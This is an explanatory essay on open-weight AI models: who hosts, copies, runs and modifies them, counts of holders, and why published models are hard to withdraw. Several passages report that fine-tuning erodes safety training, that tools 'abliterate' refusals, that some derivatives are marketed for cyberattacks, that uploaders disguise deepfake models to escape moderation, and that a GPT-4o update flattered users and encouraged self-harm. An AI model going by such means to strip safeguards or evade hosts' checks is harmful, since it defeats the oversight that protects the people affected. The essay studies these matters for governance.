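# Human control over the copying of AI models after their weights are published

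## What does publishing a model's weights hand over?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Finding good values for the weights takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying them only requires transferring a file. Any person or organisation with a copy can then run the model, alter it and pass it on without asking the developer. Researchers disagree about whether humans still control which models are copied once the weights are published.

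Companies and journalists often call these models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term because open source traditionally means that code, data and methods are public too, and many developers who publish weights keep their training data private. The missing parts matter little for copying, because someone with the weights and some standard software can run the model or train it further, even if they can't rebuild it from scratch without the training data. Developers can also attach legal conditions to the weights. Meta, for instance, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence for its Llama models (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Untangling AI Openness*). Such conditions restrain people who fear a lawsuit, but they don't prevent anyone else from running the model.

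A developer can instead keep the weights private and sell access. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude send text through a chat page or an API (an interface through which one program calls another) and get text back without ever receiving the weights. The developer can watch how people use the model, cut off a customer, add safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses each of these powers over that copy.

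In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model whose weights it keeps, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that stores and distributes models), and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing an existing copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a hub can remove a model from its pages, but nobody can take back all the copies people have already made.

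### The decisions that change hands

While a model is available only through an API, its developer makes every decision about its copies or sets the terms on which a business partner decides. Publishing the weights splits this authority into at least seven separate decisions, spread among different parties.

| Decision | What it settles | Who makes it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Whether the public can find and fetch a version | Model hubs, and anyone else with a server |
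| Repackage | Whether a version exists that runs on cheap hardware or in popular software | Repackagers, who convert other people's models and republish them |
| Download | Whether one more copy comes into being, and of which version | Anyone with a connection and disk space |
| Run | What a copy does, for whom, and behind which filters | The holder of that copy |
| Modify | Whether a copy keeps the behaviour that its developer trained into it | Any holder with enough skill and hardware |
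| Republish | Whether other people can get the modified version | The person who modified it, together with a hub |
| Delete | Whether a particular copy ceases to exist | The holder of that copy |

Toh and Jain describe powers that the developer loses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes powers that move from the developer to the people and firms downstream. Each description fits part of the table. The power to run, alter or delete a copy passes to whoever holds it. But a developer that keeps its model behind an API can also see all use of the model and change it for everyone at once. Nobody gains those two powers when the weights are published, because no single holder has more than a small share of the copies.

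### One invented model and its descendants

An imaginary model called Alder has eight billion weights. Its developer stores each weight in 16 bits, so the file is about 16 gigabytes. The company's managers decide to publish the model, choose a licence and upload the file to a hub. That makes Alder a base model, the published original from which other people make derivatives.

A law firm in Lisbon downloads Alder. The firm's engineer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case several thousand Portuguese contracts. The engineer chooses them with only contract work in mind. The fine-tuning also weakens Alder's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and nobody at the firm checks for this. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data eroded a model's safeguards in this way. The engineer then publishes the fine-tuned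 model as Alder-Contracts, with a tag that identifies Alder as its parent.

A hobbyist who converts models for home users in their spare time picks Alder-Contracts from a dozen fine-tunes of Alder, perhaps because its description is clear. The hobbyist quantizes the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. It loses some accuracy, but the file shrinks to about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Most people without a powerful graphics card can now use Alder-Contracts for the first time. They still can't use the other eleven fine-tunes, which the hobbyist didn't convert.

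The hub's staff decide whether the compressed version may stay on the site and how the site ranks it. Hugging Face computes a "trending score" for ranking models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) includes this score in its data on all 1.86 million models then on the hub. A programmer finds the compressed Alder-Contracts high in the listing and builds it into a note-taking application. The programmer writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the application adds to whatever the user types) and decides whether to filter the output. Everyone who installs the application downloads a copy of the weights, so thousands of people come to hold a model they didn't choose, and few of them will ever see the name Alder.

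Suppose the developer now discovers a flaw in Alder and publishes a corrected version. For the correction to reach someone taking notes on a laptop, the law firm must fine-tune again, the hobbyist must convert again, the programmer must swap the file and the user must install the update. If any one of the four does nothing, the correction doesn't reach the laptop. Tse and colleagues point out that a company hosting a proprietary model can roll out a fix to everybody, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

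Real families have a similar shape, with more branches. Laufer and colleagues traced the descendants of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and found a family of 147 models across five generations. The base model had eighteen direct derivatives, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, and one had far more than the other.

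### In what sense models reproduce

Laufer and colleagues describe such families in terms of kinship. A base model is a parent, its derivatives are children, two derivatives of the same model are siblings, and a change in some trait from parent to child is a mutation. "Reproduction" in this sense covers both the exact copy that a download creates and the altered copy that comes from fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Ordinarily, a person makes either kind of copy by typing a command or clicking a button, and the model does nothing to bring it about. The likeness to living things is loose in other ways too. For example, merging combines the weights of several models, so a child can have three or four parents.

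Although the likeness is loose, it lets us apply a very general theory to published models. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles and remarked that they hold for any entities in nature that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. The principles apply to models as follows.

1. **Variation.** The members of the population differ from one another. Some copies of Alder draft contracts, some fit on a laptop, some refuse fewer requests.
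2. **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents. A quantized copy of Alder-Contracts behaves much like Alder-Contracts. Lewontin's own condition is stricter than mere resemblance: parents that leave many descendants must tend to have offspring that do so too.
3. **Unequal copying.** Some variants leave more copies than others, because of the ways in which they differ.

When all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes over time, a process biologists call selection. Lewontin didn't specify how traits must be inherited, so they could pass through genes or culture. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI traits can be passed on even without exact copying, since a developer who trains a new model from scratch may reuse a successful model's design and training data. He gives web browsers as a precedent. Users chose Google's Chrome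 over Internet Explorer, rival companies imitated it, and Microsoft eventually built its own next browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

Selection can also occur without scarcity and without any variant dying out. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, one of which divides faster. The same applies to files. Suppose two versions of Alder start with equal numbers of copies, and the first doubles every month while the second doubles every two months. After a year the first has grown 4,096-fold and the second 64-fold. The first now makes up more than 98 per cent of all copies, although nobody has deleted any copies of the second.

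The three conditions can be met no matter who or what causes the unequal copying. Dogs chosen by a breeder meet them, and so do bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. Showing that published models undergo selection therefore would not show whether anyone controls it. In Alder's case, the selectors, meaning the people whose choices affected the outcome, included the hobbyist, the hub's staff and the programmer. Each of them was thinking about something narrower than the future of the family.

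### Control over a copy and control over the population

"Control" has two meanings here. Control over a copy is the power to run, change or delete that copy. Control over the population is the power to change which versions spread overall, and it can belong to a person, an institution or a process such as a ranking formula. Having full control of one kind doesn't require having any of the other.

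Complete control over one copy of a published model gives no control over the spread of other copies. For example, a hospital might keep Alder on one computer in a locked room, with no network connection. Its technicians could decide who uses the model and for what, and they could retrain it or wipe the disk without outside interference. Meanwhile, a version of Alder with its safety training removed might be circulating on hubs, with the number of copies doubling every month. Even if the technicians disapproved, wiping their own disk would remove only one copy of Alder from the world and would not slow the spread of the altered version.

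Before publication, the developer controls every copy and therefore the whole population of copies, so there is no need to distinguish the two powers. After publication, there may be a million holders in the hospital's position, each with full authority over one copy and almost none over the rest. The dispute is about how much control over the population those holders have collectively.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks these choices add up to a dispersed form of human control. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the uncoordinated and often unconscious choices of thousands of people, Boudry writes, and that was still a kind of breeding. This extends the argument Boudry and Friederich made in *The Selfish Machine?* for seeing AI development as domestication. Having many selectors with different tastes might even make the population less likely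 to converge on one dangerous type.

*Evolvable AI*, by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), takes the opposite view. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that with open weights, copying takes few resources and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed, so the situation "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they propose keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralised human control.

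## How many parties hold, run and modify open-weight models?

Boudry argues for dispersed control and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue against it, but they all assume that a great many people hold copies of published models. Nobody keeps a register of copies, and the available figures are all indirect. Hubs record downloads and accounts, security researchers scan the internet for machines that run models, and makers of software for running models at home announce their user numbers.

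The answer also depends on what holders do with the weights. Holders include people who downloaded a model in 2024 and forgot about it, as well as people who publish a new version every week.

### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest account of downloads. It covers every prominent open-weight language model since ChatGPT, about 1,500 in all, but excludes image generators and embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search and sorting). The data up to July 2025 are Hugging Face's figures for six leading developers, with extreme spikes filtered out. Since then, Lambert and Brand's own program has recorded each model's running total daily. By March 2026 the models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Elsewhere Lambert and Brand put the total for the same models above 3 billion, and they don't reconcile the two numbers.

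Lambert and Brand's count of language model downloads equals about a quarter of the world's population, but it does not measure how many parties hold a model. They count any request to the address from which Hugging Face serves a model's files, whether a person or a program sends it, so one party can account for thousands of downloads of the same model.

If a bank's engineer downloads Alder once and puts it on an internal server for 20,000 employees to use, that counts as one download. A start-up with five programmers might use a service that tests its code after every change. Each time, the service starts a blank temporary machine, installs everything the code needs, including a fresh copy of Alder, runs the tests and wipes the machine. At forty changes a day, the start-up adds 14,600 downloads a year, but it is still one holder and usually ends the day with no more copies than it had that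 morning.

Fetching of this kind probably makes up a large part of all traffic. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that is several years old, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. That is more than seven million a day, far too many to be people trying it for the first time. Lambert and Brand exclude this model from their total, but the language models also show signs of such fetching. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone, or about twelve for each of the 13 million users Hugging Face (2026) had reached by the end of 2025.

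Some people inflate download counts on purpose. The Hacker News (2026) described a malicious repository (the page on a hub that holds one model's files) that posed as an OpenAI privacy filter. It topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a figure its creators had probably faked to win trust. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, removed repeat downloads by the same user, and AI World points out that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 then look much more popular.

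Other gaps make the count too low. Lambert and Brand mention rival hubs such as ModelScope, and cloud companies that serve customers from their own stored copy of a model. They still think their main trends hold, because every other usage figure they could find correlates strongly with downloads. That is a fair defence of a ranking, since Qwen still comes out ahead of Llama if repeated downloads multiply every total by roughly the same factor. But it doesn't help with counting holders, because nobody knows the factor.

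Even the ranking has exceptions. Lambert and Brand also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies that host models. MiMo-V2-Flash, a large model that Xiaomi published in December 2025, accounted for 27.2 per cent of the text that OpenRouter's leading open-weight models processed in January 2026, but it did not have a correspondingly high number of downloads. The people who sent those requests used a host's copy without holding one themselves. More people therefore use open-weight models than hold them, perhaps many more.

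Models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about 75 per cent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and models with seven to nine billion, Alder's size, account for a third. Compressed versions of such models run on an ordinary laptop, so hardware costs stop few people in richer countries from holding a copy. But automated systems also download small models more often, because they load quickly and cost little to run, so the 75 per cent figure overstates how often people choose them. Automated downloads inflate the counts for large models too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by late May 2026, though hardly any home computer can run it.

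Lambert and Brand's figures on derivatives come closer to counting people who do something with a model. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new derivatives were based on Qwen and 11 per cent on Meta's Llama. Google's Gemma had accounted for about a tenth over the preceding year. In December 2023, 57 per cent of new derivatives were based on models from the French developer Mistral, and Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024. People who modify models evidently switch to another family within months when a better one appears.

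Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has a tag naming its parent, its parent is on their list, it has more than five downloads, and it isn't just a conversion for home use. If Alder were on the list, the Lisbon firm's Alder-Contracts would qualify after its sixth download, but the hobbyist's compressed version would never qualify. Lambert and Brand exclude conversions to keep popular small models from swamping the figures, which makes sense for measuring fine-tuning but leaves out the people who repackage models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on home computers. Qwen's developers had published only 54 of them. The count would also miss Alder-Contracts if the law firm had kept it on its own server, as a firm with confidential contracts well might, because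 no hub would have any record of it.

### Accounts and repositories

Counting accounts gives a better estimate of the number of parties than counting downloads does. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote that more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators and more than 200,000 companies use the site, which offers more than 3 million models.

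Some of Hugging Face's 18 million users have never downloaded a language model. The site also offers 500,000 datasets and a million small applications that run in a browser, and a user may have come only for those, or have left years ago. Some people have two accounts. But anyone can download most of the site's models without an account, and people who use Ollama (a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware) usually get their models from Ollama's registry rather than from Hugging Face. The number of people who have ever downloaded a model could therefore be above or below 18 million. Huang doesn't explain what qualifies a company for the 200,000, and one engineer with a work email address may be enough.

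Repositories are easier to count exactly. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a security researcher scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face, 3,273,389 of them on 26 November 2026. There were 2.43 million in January, according to theCUBE Research. Each repository belongs to one account, so at most about 3.3 million accounts can have a public model there. The true number must be far smaller, since repackagers and large companies each own hundreds or thousands of repositories. Some repositories contain no model. The researcher found one account that had created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting. The researcher also examined 572,184 chat templates, the short scripts that format a conversation for a language model, which suggests that only about one repository in six holds a model for conversation.

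Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, growing by 180 to 210 a day, and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Qwen's lead is much narrower here than in Lambert and Brand's figures, where it had 69 per cent to Meta's 11, because they counted one month's new derivatives, while Hugging Face counted every derivative ever uploaded and not removed, including compressed versions.

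At least half of uploaded models have hardly any users. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. In March, five months earlier, Hugging Face had put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half. The site didn't gain nearly enough new models in between to explain the difference, so the two figures must have been counted differently.

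### Machines visible on the internet

Downloads and accounts don't show whether anyone runs the models. Security researchers have tried to find out by looking for machines running Ollama. By default, an Ollama server accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. If the owner changes one setting, it answers anyone who can reach it and lists the models it holds on request. A researcher can therefore send a short query to every address on the internet and see which ones reply.

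The best-known search of this kind is *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of Censys, which maps machines connected to the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Over 293 days, the project recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 per cent, appeared more than a hundred times each and produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations. Another 36 per cent of hosts appeared only once.

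The headline figure of 175,000 is therefore far higher than the number of servers running at one time. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the older and still dominant form of internet address (IPv4) every day for a year from February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses with an open Ollama server, but on an average day only 13,254 responded. The median address was active for five days and 26.4 per cent were active for a single day. Each day about 770 addresses appeared and a similar number disappeared. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the one-day addresses belong to automated tests and to machines rented for a few hours. Since a rented machine or a home connection can get a new address whenever it restarts, a single holder may account for dozens of the 152,137 addresses.

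Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, but many of them offered an implausible number of other services. Censys concluded that these were decoys, which security teams set up to attract and study attackers. Removing them left about 10,600 servers. The researchers sent each of these two harmless questions, and only around 1,500 answered either one. Timeouts may explain some of the failures to answer, but a model doesn't always work on a server that lists it.

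Later counts are higher, though it's hard to tell how much of the rise is real. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported 12,269 servers, and Xu and colleagues found 16,059 on the last day of their scan that month. In April 2026, the blogger insecurestack reran a query that had returned 1,139 servers for another research team in September 2025 and got more than 25,000 (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*). But insecurestack acknowledges that the search engine had become better at recognising Ollama in the meantime. The scans suggest that between 10,000 and 30,000 open servers are running at any one time.

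These numbers can't be scaled up to the whole population of holders, because the sample includes a server only if its owner has opened it to the internet. A scan misses a student who runs a model on a laptop behind a home router, a hospital with an effective firewall, and everyone who uses a program other than Ollama. It heavily over-represents people who rent servers, follow a careless tutorial or use Ollama's ready-made package for servers, which opens the connection by default. Xu and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the addresses whose registered names gave a clue about the operator belonged to cloud and hosting companies. SentinelLABS, which classified hosts by type of network, placed 56 per cent on networks that include home internet providers, or 32 per cent under a broader grouping, and couldn't classify the network of nearly a fifth. Researchers therefore disagree on whether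 the typical open server is in a home or a data centre.

Ollama's own figures suggest how small the visible fraction is. When it announced new investment in July 2026, Ollama (2026) claimed 8.9 million monthly active developers, twice as many as in January. That implies about 4.5 million around the time Xu and colleagues counted 16,059 open servers, or roughly one open server for every 280 users. But the company's count includes people who use its cloud service, where Ollama runs the model for them, and the announcement doesn't explain how Ollama tells one developer from another. Ollama also had a reason to prefer a higher count, because it was raising money.

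In SentinelLABS's data, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families on the servers, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days. Nearly half the hosts used the same variety of 4-bit compression. SentinelLABS calls the result a "governance inversion", in which responsibility for running the models is scattered over thousands of homes and server rooms, but all of them depend on what a handful of developers chose to publish.

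The family names exaggerate this dependence. Xu and colleagues also found that Llama was the largest family, with 46 per cent of the model listings they collected. But the most common model in their data was SmolLM2, a tiny model from Hugging Face, and Mistral's model came fifth. Both were more common than several of the top ten families, yet neither is listed there as a family. Ollama's labels must therefore group models by technical design, so that "Llama" includes models that other companies trained from scratch using a similar design. SentinelLABS's family names appear to be the same labels. Xu and colleagues also recorded 26,087 different model names over the year, and the number present on a single day tripled from 1,797 to 5,643. The holders share a few designs and file formats, but they have much more variety to choose from than three families.

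Many operators seem to pay their servers little attention. Xu and colleagues found that after Ollama's developers fixed five security flaws, between 0.4 and 2.9 per cent of the addresses running a vulnerable version had upgraded by the end of the study. The share of vulnerable servers usually fell anyway, because old machines disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. These updates were to the program, not the models, and people who leave a server open to the world are probably less careful than most. Even so, the finding is a bad sign for the corrected version of Alder, which needed four people in a row to act.

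### From downloaders to publishers

These figures allow an estimate of how many people do each of the things that "holding" might mean. The low end of each range below combines all the cautious assumptions and the high end all the generous ones, so the true number probably lies well inside the range. The estimates count individual people, so ten engineers who run models at one bank count as ten, even though the bank could overrule them all.

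The first group to estimate is regular operators, people who run a language model at least once a month on hardware that they own or rent. Ollama's 8.9 million is the only large figure that refers to current use. This estimate assumes that 50 to 90 per cent of it represents distinct people, the rest being second computers and automated installations, and that 50 to 90 per cent of those people run at least one model on their own hardware rather than relying wholly on the company's cloud. It also assumes that other programs add 20 to 100 per cent more people, whom Ollama's figure leaves out. The low end is 8.9 million × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 2.7 million, and the high end is 8.9 million × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2, or about 14 million.

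More people have tried a model than still run one. Ollama reports almost a million new installations a week. If it averaged between half a million and a million a week from January to July, it was installed 13 to 27 million times while the number of active users grew by about 4.5 million. Some of the extra installations were reinstallations or tests, and some were by people who lost interest. It seems reasonable to assume that for each person who regularly runs a model, two to four have ever downloaded one, which gives a range of 5 to 58 million people who have downloaded a model. Hugging Face's 18 million users fall within that range.

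There is almost no evidence on how many people modify models, because private modifications leave no public trace. The estimate assumes that between 2 and 10 per cent of regular operators fine-tune, merge or quantize a model in a given year. This is the weakest of the assumptions, and a survey of a random sample of operators would be more useful than any refinement of it.

The number of publishers is easier to estimate. Models from Qwen, Google and Meta have about 292,000 derivatives in total. Other model families, missing tags and growth since August could raise the number of language-model derivatives to 600,000, which is close to the number of chat templates in the November scan. If the average publisher has released three to ten derivatives, with a few prolific repackagers raising the average, then between 30,000 and 200,000 people have published a modified language model.

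| Group | Calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever downloaded a language model on purpose | Regular operators × 2 to 4 | 5 million | 58 million |
| Run one at least monthly on their own or rented hardware | Ollama's 8.9 million, less duplicates and cloud-only users, plus users of other software | 2.7 million | 14 million |
| Modify one in the course of a year | 2 to 10 per cent of regular operators | 53,000 | 1.4 million |
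| Have published a modified version | 300,000 to 600,000 derivatives, at ten to three per person | 30,000 | 200,000 |

The rows of the table aren't independent. For instance, if 200,000 people have published modifications, the number who make modifications is unlikely to be as low as 53,000. The table also leaves out people like the users of the imaginary note-taking application, who may well outnumber the deliberate holders.

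"Millions of holders" passes the test if it means people who know they have a copy. Even after the discounts already made, Ollama's figure would have to be nearly three times too high for the low estimate of regular operators to fall below one million. "Millions of breeders" would not pass, as there are between 13 and 480 regular operators for every person who has published a modified model. Boudry's comparison with crops and dogs needs only thousands of breeders, so tens of thousands of publishers would be enough. But most of what they publish is hardly used. If derivatives are downloaded as often as other models on Hugging Face, about one in seven has reached 200 downloads. That would leave between 43,000 and 86,000 modified models with even a small following, published by a smaller number of people.

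## Can a published model be withdrawn?

When a model's owner or the hub's staff delete its page, the hub stops serving the model's files, but copies that people have already downloaded remain on their disks. These copies are ordinary files with no mechanism for checking whether the original still exists, and the programs that run them work without an internet connection. The hub can't ask everyone who has a copy to delete it, because people can download most models without using an account or giving their name.

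Suppose Alder's developer deletes the model a year after publishing it. The Lisbon law firm keeps drafting contracts as before. Alder-Contracts and the hobbyist's compressed version remain available on their own pages, because each has a full set of weights and doesn't need the parent's files. Programs break if they download Alder from its old address during installation, but a programmer can repair them by entering the address of another copy. How easily the programmer finds one depends on who else has uploaded it.

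### The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so a company has no central server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

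The same day, somebody proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own documentation on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A day later, somebody proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies, and it complied. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also warned users not to upload the weights. Two weeks later Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded LLaMA from another server. Hundreds of users had copied the script into their own repositories, and Meta's agent stated that all or most of these infringed as well. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

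Meta got some uploads and a popular script removed from two large sites, but the torrents survived, and CyberScoop described the model as easily available through a variety of them. In June two US senators complained to Meta that anyone in the world could get the model without oversight (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The takedowns may have made LLaMA harder to find for people who looked only on well-known sites, but anyone willing to install a torrent program could still get it. In July Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, which left little reason to look for the leaked version.

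Meta had a stronger legal position here than most developers would, because it had never licensed the public to copy LLaMA. Legal pressure works better on people who can be identified and located. Techyon reports that the project behind Heretic, a free tool that strips out a model's tendency to refuse requests, received a legal notice from a firm acting for Meta and removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled. Anyone with the tool and a copy of Llama can make those derivatives again.

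### When publishers withdraw their own models

The New York company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024. By then, people had built thousands of derivatives from it. The deletion removed the address from which many programs downloaded the model, but other people had the files, and the licence allowed them to republish. Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face itself. One was under an account named after the model, with a note that the page is a mirror unconnected with Runway, and users could find it by searching for the model's name.

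After Microsoft took down the official pages for Mage-Flow, a family of small image models, users shared links to mirrors, according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*.

Some people now copy models in case they disappear. The *backups* account on Hugging Face keeps second copies of 15 models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion weights. Hugging Face's staff could delete these copies at any time, and the account's description includes a plea not to delete it. One website avoids this risk by turning models into torrents, which its operators say nobody can ever take down. But a torrent needs at least one person to keep the whole file and stay connected, so an unpopular model could still disappear without anyone removing it.

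Deletion is fairly common. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) identified 33,870 Hugging Face models from which others descend, and 1,612 of them, nearly 5 per cent, were no longer on the site. The missing models could be detected because their descendants were still there. The paper also found that a model's derivatives usually had more downloads combined than the model itself, often by a large margin. Deleting a popular base model therefore tends to leave most of its family's downloads unaffected.

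### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai hosts image generators and user-made add-ons for them. Most of these add-ons are LoRA adapters, small files of adjustments to a base model's weights, which anyone can train cheaply on a few dozen pictures. Many are made to reproduce one person's likeness. Before the ban, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804, or 15 per cent, were flagged as models of a real person.

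In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned all models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. But it had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short grace period, and users were already organising on Discord to save the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that one member's program copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. The copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity turned up nothing. Users instead went to a separate website, entered the model's old name or Civitai link, and got sample pictures and a link to the disguised copy.

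When 404 Media counted, more than 5,000 models had been moved in this way, about a tenth of the number deleted. The rest weren't necessarily gone, since the effort was still under way, people had private copies, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* notes that some models had spread to other platforms. Volunteers probably also rescued the most popular models first, in which case the tenth they had moved accounted for much more than a tenth of the use. Still, people who used to browse Civitai's listings now had to know that the lookup site existed. Of the removals described here, this one probably did the most to make models harder to find, and the companies that brought it about neither developed the models nor held copies of them.

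The lookup site also accepted a file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and 404 Media's reporter used it to find the copies. Hugging Face's staff could have done the same. But a hash only matches an identical file, so the search would have missed any copy whose uploader had changed a single number in the weights.

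### Hugging Face's rules and their enforcement

Hugging Face had no content policy for harmful models in the summer of 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. Kilcher had fine-tuned an existing language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, and it answered harmless text with racial slurs and conspiracy theories. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) recounts that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click installation. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that a model is a tool, and Gorwa and Veale agree that this makes models harder to moderate than posts or pictures, because the same file can be used for research on hate speech or for a harassment campaign.

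Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) set out updated rules a year later. They prohibit unlawful or intentionally deceptive material, any sexual content involving minors, sexual content created without the subject's explicit consent, and models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises such policies, uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will misuse their content, and Hugging Face may remove files and suspend accounts. Anyone can report a repository. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a public discussion. A drawback is that other visitors can then learn what a disguised file is for.

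To apply a ban on models "designed" for some purpose, a hosting site's staff have to work out what the uploader intended, which they can rarely tell from the weights. GitHub, which has a comparable rule, looks at how a project is configured and marketed, and at what its documentation links to. This catches people who advertise a forbidden purpose, but is much less effective against someone who labels a file "Test model".

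In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". (Abliterating a model means deleting the internal feature that produces refusals.) *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site in November. It refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests, and users had to accept some conditions before downloading it. Other accounts offered models openly marketed for attacks, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers advertised that they had tested it on ransomware. Searching the site for "abliterated" turned up close substitutes for the removed model. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

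Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes is similar. In July 2025 the AI news site Transformer reported that the company hosted dozens of adapters for making pornographic images of celebrities. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a company spokesperson said that staff were always working to identify such content and invited people to report it, but didn't say whether staff looked for it unprompted. The company removed some of the files. Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still there, including more than a dozen adapters from one user that targeted people in politics. Most of the uploaders identified in 2025 apparently still had their accounts.

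Leaving uploaders' accounts open may matter more than failing to delete some of their files. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that a small group of people often make the models that break a hub's rules, and suggested that hubs ban these users as well as delete their uploads. A banned uploader can open a new account, but loses the followers and reputation that brought people to the old one.

Politics has also affected enforcement. While Joe Biden was president, Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing. A co-founder removed one of them because he objected to impersonation without consent. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that similar models of Biden's voice stayed up. China had already banned the site by then, and the company called the ban regrettable.

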